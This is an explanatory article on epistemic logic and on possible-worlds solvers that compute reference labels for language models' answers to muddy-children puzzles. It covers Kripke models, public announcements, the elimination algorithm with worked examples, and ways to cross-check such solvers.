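# Using possible-worlds solvers to grade language models' answers about what agents know

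## What does it mean to say that an agent knows something?

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. It covers who knows what, who knows what other people know, and how this changes when someone learns something. Philosophers founded the modern subject in the mid-twentieth century, and computer scientists and economists took it up a few decades later. More recently, researchers have used it to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It suits this job because a program can often compute the answer to a question about knowledge, provided someone first describes the situation precisely enough.

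In the standard example, two children, Alice and Bob, come in from playing. Alice has mud on her forehead and Bob does not. Each child can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then asks both, in repeated rounds, whether they know if they are muddy. In the first round, Alice sees that Bob is clean, so she knows that she is muddy and says so. Bob sees mud on Alice, so he cannot tell whether he is muddy too. In the second round, Bob knows that he is clean, because if he were muddy, Alice would have been unsure in the first round.

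Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, use this puzzle to introduce a test in which a language model plays one of the children, or a character in a similar story, and must reply "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". Suppose the model plays Bob and replies "I don't know" in round two. To mark replies like this one, Gabay and colleagues wrote a symbolic solver, a program that takes a formal description of the situation and computes which of the three replies fits what the agent knows at that point. The solver's answer is the label against which the language model's reply is marked. A person can work out the right answer for two children, but a person's marking is hard to trust when there are ten children and each sees only some of the others. A second language model might go wrong at the same step as the first, so their agreement wouldn't show that the reply was right.

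So the label inherits whatever definition of knowledge sits inside the solver.

### Possible worlds and the Kripke model

An agent (a person, a program, or anything else whose knowledge is in question) usually has incomplete information, which leaves several possibilities open. The agent knows a statement if the statement is true in all of those possibilities. This definition derives from the work of the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka.

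A possible world is one complete way the facts could be, and it consists of a truth value for every basic statement. The puzzle has two basic statements, "Alice is muddy" and "Bob is muddy", so there are four possible worlds. Using M for muddy and C for clean, with Alice's letter first, we can label them MM, MC, CM and CC. The actual world, the one the children are in, is MC.

Before the father speaks, Alice can see only Bob's forehead, so two worlds in which it looks the same are indistinguishable to her. She cannot tell MM from CM, or MC from CC. Bob can see only Alice's forehead, so he cannot tell MM from MC, or CM from CC.

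| In this world | Alice considers possible | Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| MM | MM, CM | MM, MC |
| MC (actual) | MC, CC | MM, MC |
| CM | MM, CM | CM, CC |
| CC | MC, CC | CM, CC |

This table is a Kripke model, which takes its name from the logician Saul Kripke. In the usual notation, which van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, set out with minor differences, a Kripke model is a triple $M = (W, R, V)$. $W$ is a non-empty set of worlds. $R$ supplies a relation $R_i$ for each agent $i$, where $w R_i v$ means that agent $i$, in world $w$, considers world $v$ possible. $V$ fixes which basic statements are true in which world. Knowledge then has a one-line truth clause:

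$$M, w \models K_i p \quad \text{if and only if} \quad M, v \models p \text{ for every } v \text{ such that } w R_i v.$$

The left-hand side means "at world $w$ of the Kripke model $M$, agent $i$ knows that $p$". To evaluate it, we check whether $p$ is true in every world that agent $i$ considers possible from $w$.

In the actual world, MC, Alice considers MC and CC possible. Bob is clean in both, so "Alice knows that Bob is clean" is true. Alice is muddy in MC but clean in CC, so "Alice knows that she is muddy" is false, even though she is in fact muddy.

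The statement $p$ may itself be about knowledge, in which case the clause applies twice. "Bob knows that Alice knows that Bob is clean" is a second-order statement because it nests one piece of knowledge inside another. At MC, Bob considers both MC and MM possible. Alice knows that Bob is clean at the first, but not at the second, because he is muddy there. The second-order statement is therefore false at MC, since Alice lacks that knowledge in one of the worlds Bob considers possible.

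What Bob does know is that Alice knows *whether* he is muddy. An agent knows that $p$ if $p$ is true in every world the agent considers possible; an agent knows whether $p$ if $p$ has the same truth value in all of those worlds, be it true or false. In symbols, knowing whether is $K_i p \lor K_i \neg p$. At MM Alice knows that Bob is muddy, and at MC she knows that he is clean, so at both of the worlds Bob considers possible she knows one or the other. (The similar-looking $K_i(p \lor \neg p)$ is true of everybody all the time. It amounts to knowing that Bob is either muddy or not.)

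The difference between knowing *that* and knowing *whether* can change the correct answer. Van Ditmarsch (2026) points out in *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* that the father's question differs between printings of the puzzle. If he asks children to step forward when they know *that* they are muddy, only the muddy ones do. If he asks them to step forward when they know *whether* they are muddy, the clean ones also step forward, one round after the muddy ones. In round two, Bob should therefore stay put under the first wording and step forward under the second. A test that allows the answers "Yes", "No" and "I don't know" is about knowing *whether*.

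Four worlds are enough here because all the uncertainty comes from not knowing who is muddy. Sometimes a Kripke model needs several worlds with the same facts but different knowledge. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give an example in which Bob is running late for a job interview with Alice. He leaves a message asking a mutual acquaintance, Carol, to warn her, but Carol doesn't pick it up in time. Alice does not know that Bob is late, but for all Bob knows, she does. To represent his uncertainty, the Kripke model must contain two worlds in which Alice is on time and Bob is late, one where she knows he is late and one where she doesn't. Describing a situation therefore sometimes requires specifying what people think others know, as well as the facts.

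### Knowledge, belief and the rules for each

The relations $R_i$ have been unrestricted so far, and different restrictions yield different notions. The usual choice for knowledge is the logic S5, which requires each agent's relation to be an equivalence relation. Such a relation sorts the worlds into groups, and the agent can distinguish worlds in different groups but not worlds in the same group. Three properties of knowledge follow from this requirement.

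- Whatever an agent knows is true, because the actual world is always among the worlds the agent considers possible.
- An agent who knows something knows that they know it (positive introspection).
- An agent who does not know something knows that they do not (negative introspection).

Belief needs a looser rule, since people believe false things. The usual choice is KD45, which keeps both kinds of introspection but replaces truth with consistency. The agent must consider at least one world possible, but it need not be the actual one. Suppose Alice feels certain, for no good reason, that her face is clean. At both MC and CC, the only world she considers possible is CC. At MC, she believes that she is clean, believes that she believes it, and is wrong. KD45 allows this, but S5 does not, because it requires her to consider MC possible at MC. Even KD45 does not let Alice believe both that she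 is clean and that she is muddy, because then she would consider no world possible.

S5 is not obviously a good account of the ordinary word "know". Van Ditmarsch and colleagues call all its principles idealisations and consider negative introspection the most debatable. Their example is a reader who has never heard of Moore's paradox, a puzzle about sentences such as "it is raining but I don't believe it". It is unclear whether that reader knew, before opening the book, that they did not know what the paradox was. Hintikka rejected negative introspection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). He held that a situation in which an agent has learned more counts as possible from one in which the agent has learned less, but not the other way round. The relation is therefore not symmetric and cannot be an equivalence.

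These objections have much less force in the muddy children puzzle. There, two worlds are indistinguishable to a child exactly when the child sees the same foreheads in both. This relation is an equivalence, so S5 follows from the set-up. Under the truth clause, agents also draw every logical consequence of what they know. That is a large idealisation, and whether a grader may hold anyone to it is a separate dispute.

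Suppose an agent has consistent beliefs and negative introspection about knowledge. Suppose also that the agent believes whatever they know and, when they believe something, believes that they know it. These four assumptions, each of which sounds harmless, together imply that the agent knows everything they believe, so the difference between knowledge and belief disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this result to Kraus and Lehmann in 1986. Giving up any one of the assumptions avoids it, so anyone who writes test questions about knowledge and belief in the same story has to decide which one to give up.

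### Announcements and common knowledge

The table above describes the children before their father speaks. His remark is a public announcement, meaning a true statement that everyone hears and that everyone knows everyone hears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), a public announcement removes every world in which the statement is false and leaves the relations among the remaining worlds unchanged.

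The announcement "At least one of you is muddy" removes CC, the only world where it is false. In MC, Alice considered both MC and CC possible before the announcement. Now only MC is left, so she knows that she is muddy. Bob still considers MM and MC possible. When Alice says that she knows, her answer works as a second announcement. It removes MM and CM, because she would still be unsure in either. Only MC remains, so Bob knows that he is clean. The label for round two is "No", and the language model that replied "I don't know" was wrong.

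The rule assumes that announcements are true and that everyone accepts them without question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as unrealistic in much of everyday life. Logicians use a more general device, the event model, to handle whispers, lies and half-heard remarks.

With two children, Alice and Bob, and mud only on Alice, she sees no mud and learns from the father that there is some. Suppose instead that there is a third child, Carol, and that Alice and Bob are both muddy. Alice sees mud on Bob, Bob sees it on Alice, and Carol sees it on both. The father appears to be telling them something they all know already, yet without his announcement none of them could work out whether their own face is muddy.

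With three children, each either muddy or clean, there are eight possible worlds. The actual one is MMC (Alice muddy, Bob muddy, Carol clean). Alice cannot see her own forehead, so she considers CMC possible. In CMC, Bob would see two clean faces and consider CCC possible, the world with no mud. So although everyone knows that somebody is muddy, Alice does not know that Bob knows it. The father's announcement deletes CCC, so Alice then knows that Bob knows.

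The announcement makes it common knowledge that somebody is muddy, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In a Kripke model, a statement is common knowledge at a world if it is true in every world reachable from there in any number of steps, where each step can follow any agent's relation. Before the announcement, two steps lead from MMC through CMC to CCC, where nobody is muddy. The announcement removes CCC, so afterwards no path leads to a world without mud.

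*Grounded Continuation* (2026), a paper on checking conversations with language models as they unfold, traces this three-child case and counts the worlds that survive each stage: eight at the start, seven after the father's announcement, four after his first request, and one after his second. The count drops to four because nobody steps forward at the first request. If exactly one child were muddy, that child would have seen two clean faces and stepped forward, so everyone can delete the three worlds with one muddy child. Alice had been unable to choose between MMC and CMC. With CMC deleted, she knows that she is muddy, and Bob knows that he is muddy by the same reasoning. They step forward at the second request, which leaves only MMC, and Carol learns that she is clean.

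Without the father's first remark, the children would learn nothing from the silence. In each of the original eight worlds, every child is unsure about their own forehead, so "nobody steps forward" is true in all eight and rules out none of them, however often he repeats his request.

It also matters that the father speaks in public. Van Ditmarsch describes a variant in which the father says only that he will privately hand each child an envelope with information about the mud, without saying when. Every child gets the envelope before the first request. With two muddy children, nobody ever steps forward. When Bob stands still, Alice cannot tell whether it is because he sees mud on her or because his envelope has not yet arrived. Each child has received the same information as in the original puzzle, but doesn't know that the others have received it too.

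Private messages generally fail to create common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues imagine Ann e-mailing Bob the date of a dinner. Once he has read the message, Bob knows the date and knows that Ann knows it, but Ann cannot be sure that he has read it. He replies, she reads the reply, and now he cannot be sure that she has. Each further e-mail adds another layer of knowledge, but no number of e-mails makes the date common knowledge. A phone call does so at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives a classroom example in which every student may arrive knowing that the instructor will be late, each thinking they are the only one who knows, until one of them says it out loud.

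The Kripke model for the muddy children puzzle also relies on common knowledge from the start. As Artemov (2022) states in *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic*, it is common knowledge that each child knows whether each of the others is muddy, and that no child knows whether they are muddy themselves. So in all eight worlds, Bob knows that Alice can see well enough to tell whether the other children are muddy.

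Publicly announcing a basic fact, such as "Alice is muddy", provably makes it common knowledge, but announcing a statement about knowledge may not. When the children stay silent after the father's first request, they in effect announce "none of us knows whether we are muddy". This is true when they announce it, but the announcement lets Alice and Bob work out whether they are muddy, so it becomes false. The correct reply for the same child can therefore be "I don't know" in one round and "Yes" in the next, even though the same children are muddy in both.

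### Where the ideas come from

Medieval logicians worked on rules for knowledge, and the English philosopher Ralph Strode published a general system of them in 1387. The modern subject begins with a 1951 work by Georg Henrik von Wright and especially with Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which interpreted knowing in terms of possible worlds. In the same years, Kripke worked on the semantics of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, and supplied the general form of model now named after him. The idea of common knowledge came from separate work by the philosopher David Lewis and the sociologist Morris Friedell, who arrived at it independently in 1969. Robert Aumann brought it into economics in 1976.

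The puzzle is older than the logic, though nobody is sure by how much. Van Ditmarsch traces it to a footnote in an 1823 edition of Rabelais, which describes a parlour game. Two players secretly blacken their fingers with burnt cork and pinch their neighbours' faces. Everybody laughs, and each victim thinks the joke is on somebody else. He admits that finding an epistemic puzzle in this takes some interpretation. He found nothing from the 1830s to the 1930s. In Japan the puzzle is called Dirac's Riddle, supposedly because the physicist Paul Dirac told it there on his visit in 1929, but the evidence is indirect and includes a 1941 detective novel that starts from the riddle. The earliest direct twentieth-century source he knows is Maurice Kraitchik's *Mathematical Recreations* of 1942, in which a joker paints the faces of three sleeping philosophers. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood told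 the puzzle about three ladies in a railway carriage, and Gamow and Stern told it about forty unfaithful wives in a 1958 puzzle book.

The early versions don't specify who should think what, and when. One philosopher works out that his face is black while the other two, who are equally clever and in the same position, go on laughing. The version that Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and their co-authors made standard from the 1980s on solves this by having the father repeat his question, so that all the children answer at the same time in each round. Without these rounds, a solver would have no definite moment to label.

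In 1989, Jan Plaza published a paper on how public announcements generate common knowledge. The survey *Dynamic Epistemic Logics* calls it pioneering because it turned attention from states of information to changes in information. Baltag, Moss and Solecki extended the approach to private suspicions in 1998. This work grew into dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), which studies how knowledge and belief change through announcements and other events. *MindGames* (2023) tests language models on DEL problems that are generated by computer and put into English, many of them variations on the muddy children puzzle.

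## How does a solver work out who knows what?

In the examples so far, a reader could delete the impossible worlds by hand. The solver that Gabay and colleagues wrote makes the same deletions automatically, and it also handles groups in which each agent sees only some of the others. It needs five inputs: the number of agents $n$, who can see whom, the actual world, a number $q$, and whether the opening announcement was "at least $q$ of you are muddy" or "at most $q$ of you are muddy". For each round, it computes which agents know their own status. An agent knows her status if she knows *whether* she is muddy, so a clean agent who has worked out that she is clean counts.

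The observation matrix $O$ records who sees whom. Its entry $(i, j)$ is 1 if agent $i$ can see the status of agent $j$, and 0 otherwise. The matrix replaces the relations in a Kripke model. Agent $i$ cannot tell two worlds apart if they agree about everyone she sees, so row $i$ determines her relation. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar device, a list of the facts that each agent observes. In both cases the relation is an equivalence, so a solver built this way works in S5 and cannot represent a false belief.

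### The elimination algorithm

The solver does most of this in a subroutine called FindKnowers, which finds the agents who would know their own status if a given world $w$ were the actual world. Its inputs include $w$ and the list $W$ of worlds not yet ruled out. For each agent $i$, it reads from row $i$ which agents she sees, selects the worlds in $W$ that agree with $w$ about those agents, and compares her status across them. If her status is the same in all of them, she knows it. This check applies the truth clause for knowledge from the previous section to "agent $i$ is muddy" and its negation at once.

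The main procedure calls the subroutine over and over:

1. List every world in which the opening announcement is true. This list is $W$.
2. Run FindKnowers on the actual world. The result, $K_t$, is the set of agents who know their own status in round $t$. Record it.
3. If only one world is left, nobody has anything more to learn. Record the same set for all later rounds and stop.
4. Run FindKnowers on every world in $W$, and keep only the worlds where the result is exactly $K_t$.
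5. If step 4 removed nothing, later rounds will remove nothing either. Record the same set for all of them and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the shorter list.

In step 4, the agents learn from each other. Their answers in a round work as a public announcement that the agents in $K_t$ know their own status and the rest do not. If a different set of agents would have known their status in world $w$, the announcement is false there, and the solver removes $w$. The solver must therefore run the subroutine on every world, not just the actual one, to find out what the agents would have answered in each.

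The answers in a round are simultaneous, so step 4 has to test every world against the list as it stood at the start of the round. Deleting worlds from $W$ while looping through it will produce wrong labels. Suppose three children can all see each other, they are told "at least one of you is muddy", and the actual world is 011 (child 0 clean, children 1 and 2 muddy). In round 1 no child knows whether she is muddy, so the loop should delete the three worlds with a single muddy child. But if it deletes 001 before testing 011 against the shortened list, child 1 seems to know already that she is muddy, and the program deletes the actual world.

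The procedure covers at most $n + 1$ rounds, and its output for each round is a set of agents. The label is "I don't know" if the queried agent is not in the set for the queried round. Otherwise it is "Yes" or "No" according to her actual status, since in S5 whatever an agent knows is true. Her pivotal round is the first round whose set includes her, which is the first in which she can work out her own status.

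### Three agents with partial views

Number three agents 0, 1 and 2, and write a world as three digits in that order, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean. Agent 0 sees only agent 1. Agent 1 sees only agent 2. Agent 2 sees both of the others. The observation matrix is

$$O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The announcement is "at least two of you are muddy". It is true in four of the eight worlds: 110, 101, 011 and 111. For each of these, the next table lists the worlds each agent would consider possible and the agents who would know whether they are muddy.

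| If this world is actual | Agent 0 considers possible | Agent 1 considers possible | Agent 2 considers possible | Who knows in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 110, 011, 111 | 110 | 110, 111 | agent 1 |
| 101 | 101 | 101, 011, 111 | 101 | agents 0 and 2 |
| 011 | 110, 011, 111 | 101, 011, 111 | 011 | agent 2 |
| 111 | 110, 011, 111 | 101, 011, 111 | 110, 111 | nobody |

The last column has a different entry in every row, so the first round of answers always reveals which world is actual, and everybody knows everything in round 2.

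Let the actual world be 011. Agent 2 sees that agent 0 is clean and agent 1 is muddy. At least two agents are muddy, so she must be muddy too, and she says that she knows. Agent 1 sees only agent 2, who is muddy. The other muddy agent could be agent 0, agent 1 or both, so she says that she does not know. Agent 0 does not know either. Step 2 records {2} as the set of agents who know, and step 4 keeps only the world 011, because in no other world would agent 2 alone have known. In round 2 the set is {0, 1, 2}. The label for agent 1 is "I don't know" in round 1 and "Yes" in round 2.

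Agent 1 could work this out without a table. If she were clean, the actual world would be 101, and agent 0 would have seen a clean face and known in round 1. If all three were muddy, agent 2 would not have known. Agent 0 did not know and agent 2 did, so 011 is the only world left.

The word "exactly" in step 4 matters because some treatments of the puzzle use a cruder update, which records only whether anybody knows, and this can change the result. Van Ditmarsch (2025) finds that the two updates give the same result in the standard muddy children puzzle but different results when the opening announcement leaves a different set of worlds. They also differ here. In world 011, somebody knows in round 1, which is also true in 110 and 101, so the cruder update deletes only 111. Agent 1 still cannot tell 011 from 101. Somebody would know in each of the three remaining worlds, so no later round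 deletes anything, and a solver with the cruder update would give agent 1 the label "I don't know" in every round.

What the agents say also matters. In the puzzles of Gabay and colleagues, they report only *that* they know, not whether they are muddy or clean. In *A Note on a Generalization of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (Gierasimczuk and Szymanik, 2011), the father tells any child who knows their status to announce it. Announcing the status makes no difference when everyone sees everyone else, because the others can already see it. When some children can't see each other, it can give them a good deal of new information.

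In one of the ten-child puzzles that Gabay and colleagues print, at least eight of the children, numbered 0 to 9, are muddy. Child 0 sees that children 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 are muddy and that child 9 is clean. She cannot see children 1, 6 and 8, or herself. In round 1, children 4, 5, 6 and 7 say that they know whether they are muddy, because they can see their own foreheads. Gabay and colleagues fill the matrix of who sees whom at random, and they prevent only child 0 from seeing herself. These four children would know in any world, so their answers rule out no worlds. If they had also said whether they were muddy, child 0 would have learned at once that child 6 is muddy.

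In round 2, children 2 and 3 say that they know as well. Child 3 sees children 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. If all five were muddy, she couldn't tell whether she was the only clean child or there were none. In either case, nobody could have seen two clean faces, which is the only way to know in round 1 without seeing yourself. Round 1 would therefore have gone just as it did, and child 3 would still be unsure in round 2. Since she does know, she must see a clean face. Child 0 can see that children 2, 4, 5 and 7 are muddy, so the clean face must be child 8's. The announcement allows only two clean children, and these are children 8 and 9, so child 0 is muddy and the label in round 3 is "Yes".

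### When everyone sees everyone else

In the standard puzzle, the matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ones everywhere else. Here the solver skips the elimination and uses a formula. Suppose that $k$ agents are muddy and the announcement is "at least $q$ of you are muddy", with $q$ at least 1. Then

- the muddy agents first know their status in round $k - q + 1$;
- the clean agents, if there are any, first know theirs in round $k - q + 2$.

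Van Ditmarsch proves the case $q = 1$ by induction on the number of muddy children. For general $q$, it is easier to induct on the rounds and track which worlds are left.

**Claim.** If nobody knew their status in any earlier round, the worlds left at the start of round $r$ are exactly those with at least $q + r - 1$ muddy agents.

For $r = 1$, the claim is the announcement itself. Now assume the claim holds at the start of round $r$, and take any remaining world, with $m$ muddy agents.

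A muddy agent in this world sees $m - 1$ muddy faces, so the total is $m - 1$ if she is clean and $m$ if she is muddy. She can rule out the lower total only if no worlds with $m - 1$ muddy agents are left on the list, which by assumption means that $m = q + r - 1$. A clean agent sees $m$ muddy faces, so the total could be $m$ or $m + 1$. Worlds with either total are still on the list, so she does not know whether she is muddy.

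In round $r$, then, the muddy agents know their own state in the worlds with exactly $q + r - 1$ muddy agents, and no agent knows its own state in any other remaining world. If nobody speaks up, the solver removes the worlds with exactly $q + r - 1$ muddy agents and keeps those with at least $q + r$, as claimed for round $r + 1$.

The formula follows. As long as $q + r - 1$ is smaller than $k$, nobody knows and the rounds go on. When $r = k - q + 1$, the two numbers are equal, and the muddy agents know. Their answers delete every world with more than $k$ muddy agents, since nobody would have known there. They also delete every other world with exactly $k$, because in those worlds a different set of agents would have been muddy and would have spoken up. Only the actual world is left, so the clean agents know one round later. ∎

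The proof relies on $q$ being at least 1 when it uses silence to rule out the worlds with exactly $q + r - 1$ muddy agents. If $q = 0$, the world to rule out in round 1 has no muddy agents, so silence can't rule it out because nobody in that world would speak up. This is the case in which the father has told the children nothing. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* proves by induction that silence never helps them in this case. The solver's code treats "at least 0" as a special case and returns "does not know" for every round.

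The announcement "at most $q$ of you are muddy" is equivalent to "at least $n - q$ of you are clean", so the same proof applies with "muddy" and "clean" swapped. The $n - k$ clean agents know first, in round $(n - k) - (n - q) + 1 = q - k + 1$. This announcement is uninformative when $q = n$. The code uses $|k - q| + 1$ for both kinds of announcement.

The standard result also has a machine-checked proof. *Tool support for reasoning in display calculi* (2016) uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to show that the solution when the children are told "at least one of you is muddy" can be derived, for every number of muddy children, in a formal calculus for dynamic epistemic logic. For example, if there are a hundred children and all are muddy, they all know they are muddy after 99 rounds of "I don't know".

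The formula fails when agents see only some of the others. In the three-agent example with actual world 011, two agents are muddy and the announcement is "at least two", so $k = q = 2$. The formula predicts that both muddy agents learn their status in round $2 - 2 + 1 = 1$. Agent 2 does, but agent 1 learns hers only in round 2. The proof assumes that a muddy agent can narrow the total down to two neighbouring numbers. Agent 1 cannot, because she does not see agent 0. If she could see that agent 0 is clean, she would know at once that she is muddy.

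The formula gives the right round in ten of the twelve cases (three agents in each of four worlds). The other failure is agent 0 in world 110. Somebody who applied the formula to partial views and spot-checked a few labels could easily conclude that all the labels were correct.

### Why a repeated "I don't know" carries information

When agents repeat "I don't know", they rule out different worlds each time, because the list of possible worlds has become shorter. The first "nobody knows" removes the worlds with exactly $q$ muddy agents, and the second removes those with exactly $q + 1$.

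Suppose ten agents all see each other, all ten are muddy, and the announcement is "at least eight of you are muddy".

| Stage | Worlds left | What has just gone |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 1,024 | |
| After "at least eight" | 56 | every world with seven or fewer muddy agents |
| After the first "nobody knows" | 11 | the 45 worlds with exactly eight |
| After the second "nobody knows" | 1 | the 10 worlds with exactly nine |

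In round 3 all ten agents know that they are muddy, as the formula predicts: $10 - 8 + 1 = 3$.

The number 1,024 is $2^{10}$, since each of the ten agents is either muddy or clean. The 56 is the number of ways to choose eight, nine or ten muddy agents out of ten, which is $45 + 10 + 1$. A computer can process a list of that size almost instantly, even though step 4 compares every world with every other. Thirty agents give $2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$ worlds, and "at least eight of you are muddy" removes fewer than three million of them. Step 4 would then make about $10^{18}$ comparisons for each agent in the first round alone, so larger problems need a more compact encoding of the worlds.

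Silence does not always help. If the same agents know their status in every remaining world, their answers rule out nothing and step 5 stops the procedure, so some agents may never learn their status. By contrast, Gierasimczuk and Szymanik point out that if every child sees all the others, the announcement "an even number of you are muddy" lets them all work out their status in round 1. Each child counts the muddy faces they see and knows they are muddy if the count is odd and clean if it is even.

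### What "correct by construction" covers

Gabay and colleagues write that their deterministic algorithm "ensures correctness by construction". The claim is fair for the step from the formal description to the label, because FindKnowers applies the definition of knowledge directly and step 4 applies the definition of a public announcement. Given the matrix, the announcement and the actual world, the procedure leaves no room for judgement or error.

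However, the guarantee covers only the procedure on paper, and a program can implement it incorrectly. The procedure also starts from the formal description, whereas the language model reads English. If the code that writes the prompt swaps the rows and columns of the matrix, "Ann sees Bob" becomes "Bob sees Ann", and the solver's label is correct for a different puzzle from the one the model was given. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the formal description is a fair reading of the story, for instance whether the agents know who can see whom.

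Errors in the code are the easiest of these to look for, because there are several independent ways to compute the same labels.

A second program can solve every puzzle with three or four agents by brute force and compare its answers with the solver's. Three agents give $2^9 = 512$ possible matrices of who sees whom, if we let agents see themselves. With the announcements "at least one", "at least two" and "at least three", and every world in which the announcement is true, that makes 6,144 puzzles. Four agents give about 2.1 million. The second program should not be a rewrite of the solver's loop, or it may repeat the same mistake. One of Behnke and colleagues' algorithms would work well. To save memory, it stores the announcements made so far instead of a shrinking list of worlds, and it tests whether a world is still possible by checking it against each announcement in turn. It is slow,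 but it can't delete worlds in the wrong order because it doesn't delete any.

Two properties are worth checking on every puzzle. The actual world must never leave the list, and an agent who knows her status in one round must know it in every later round, since removing worlds cannot make her less certain.

**The closed formula.** When everyone sees everyone else, elimination and the formula must agree. For ten agents there are 55 combinations of $q$ and $k$ to try, with $q$ at least 1 and no larger than $k$. This catches an error in counting rounds, such as starting from 0 instead of 1. It does not catch an error in reading the matrix, because the matrix for full visibility stays the same when we swap its rows and columns. The three-agent example does catch it. With rows and columns swapped, agent 1 sees both of the others, and in world 011 she knows in round 1 instead of round 2. (By coincidence,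 this is also the round that the formula gives for her. Two wrong methods can agree.)

Gierasimczuk and Szymanik give another check for full visibility, where every agent sees all the others. It also works for announcements such as "most of you are muddy". Under full visibility, only the number of muddy agents matters, not which agents they are. There are $n + 1$ possible totals and $n$ possible counts of muddy faces that an agent can see, so $2n + 1$ states are enough. For ten agents, that is 21 states instead of 1,024 worlds.

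**A second model checker.** A model checker is a general-purpose solver that accepts any Kripke model, or a compact encoding of one, and any formula. *SMCDEL* (Gattinger, 2015) describes one for dynamic epistemic logic. To test it, Gattinger wrote a program that generates random formulas and evaluates each in five ways: once directly on a Kripke model, twice on an equivalent compact encoding using different methods, and once more on each after translating it into the other form. The program reports any formula on which the answers differ, which can only happen if there is a bug, because the two forms are provably equivalent. The formulas are small, with three basic statements and three agents, and all are evaluated on the same situation, in which Alice knows everything and the others know nothing. Agreement is therefore good evidence that the code handles formulas correctly, but weaker evidence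 that it handles every pattern of who sees what.

The three-agent example is easy to enter in such a program. The user guide to Gattinger's *SMCDEL* shows the format with three muddy children. One line names the basic statements, another gives any law they must obey, and each agent has a line listing the statements that the agent observes. Our example needs three statements, the law that at least two of them are true, and the three rows of the observation matrix. We enter the round 1 answers as an announcement that agent 2 knows whether she is muddy and that agents 0 and 1 do not know whether they are. We can then ask in which worlds agent 1 knows whether she is muddy after this announcement.

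By the usual definition, "after the announcement, agent 1 knows" counts as true in any world where the announcement is false, because nobody could truthfully make it there. In the guide's example, the program lists the worlds where Alice knows her status after hearing that somebody is muddy, and the list includes the world where all the children are clean. In our example the announcement is true only in 011, so the program would list all four worlds. A tester who overlooked this would report a disagreement with the elimination algorithm where there is none. The comparison has to include only worlds where the agents could truthfully have given those answers.

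## How are larger problems, private events and false beliefs computed?

The elimination algorithm of Gabay and colleagues works through a list of possible worlds, which starts at about a billion worlds for thirty agents. The algorithm handles only events that everyone witnesses, and because it works in S5, it cannot represent an agent who is mistaken. SMCDEL, the general-purpose model checker used above as a cross-check, avoids all three limits. *MindGames* uses SMCDEL to compute labels.

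### Storing a law instead of a list of worlds

In *Symbolic Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, van Benthem, van Eijck and colleagues (2016) write the three parts of the SMCDEL input file from the previous section as a vocabulary $V$ of basic statements, a formula $\theta$ for the law, and a set $O_i$ of observed statements for each agent $i$.

The possible worlds are the combinations that satisfy the law, but the program never lists them. Each $O_i$ serves the same purpose as row $i$ in the observation matrix. A public announcement adds a clause to the law with "and", which excludes the worlds where the announcement is false.

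The law may contain only basic statements and the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if". "At least one of you is muddy" can go straight in. "None of us knows whether we are muddy" cannot, so the program first has to find a formula that is true in the same worlds and doesn't mention knowledge. It uses this rule, where $\|\varphi\|$ stands for the translation of $\varphi$:

$$\|K_i \varphi\| = \forall (V \setminus O_i)\,(\theta \to \|\varphi\|).$$

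The quantifier ranges over the statements that agent $i$ does not observe. The agent knows $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true under every assignment of truth values to those statements that the law allows. For a single statement, $\forall p\,\psi$ is short for "$\psi$ with $p$ set to true, and $\psi$ with $p$ set to false".

Take Alice and Bob just after their father has said that at least one of them is muddy. Alice is child 1, Bob is child 2, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ say that they are muddy. The law is $p_1 \lor p_2$, and Alice observes only $p_2$. Writing $\top$ for "true" and $\bot$ for "false", we get

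$$\begin{aligned}
\|K_1 p_1\| &= \forall p_1\,((p_1 \lor p_2) \to p_1)\\
&= ((\top \lor p_2) \to \top) \land ((\bot \lor p_2) \to \bot)\\
&= \top \land (p_2 \to \bot)\\
&= \neg p_2.
\end{aligned}$$

So "Alice knows that she is muddy" is true in exactly the worlds where Bob is clean. The same calculation for "Alice knows that she is clean" gives $\bot$, since nothing she could see at this stage would tell her that. She therefore knows *whether* she is muddy exactly when $\neg p_2$ is true, and Bob knows whether he is muddy exactly when $\neg p_1$ is true.

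In the original story, Alice says that she knows and Bob says that he doesn't. Their answers translate to $\neg p_2 \land p_1$. Adding this clause makes the law equivalent to $p_1 \land \neg p_2$. "Bob knows that he is clean" then becomes $\forall p_2\,((p_1 \land \neg p_2) \to \neg p_2)$, which is always true. This agrees with the label "No" for Bob in round two.

The program translates nested knowledge from the inside out. Before the father speaks, the law is $\top$. "Alice knows that Bob is clean" then translates to $\neg p_2$, because she can see him. "Bob knows that Alice knows that Bob is clean" becomes $\forall p_2\,\neg p_2$, which is false in every world. If we replace "knows that" with "knows whether" in the inner statement, the inner translation is $p_2 \lor \neg p_2$, and the whole statement is true in every world.

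The rule copes equally well with partial views. In the three-agent example of the previous section, at least two agents are muddy, agent 0 sees only agent 1, agent 1 sees only agent 2, and agent 2 sees both of the others. Agents 0 and 1 each have two unobserved statements, so their quantifiers cover four combinations. The results are short:

- agent 0 knows whether she is muddy just when $\neg p_1$;
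- agent 1 knows whether she is muddy just when $\neg p_2$;
- agent 2 knows whether she is muddy just when $\neg(p_0 \land p_1)$.

These three formulas replace the last column of the earlier table. If only agent 2 says that she knows, the answers translate to $p_1 \land p_2 \land \neg(p_0 \land p_1)$, which is true only in world 011.

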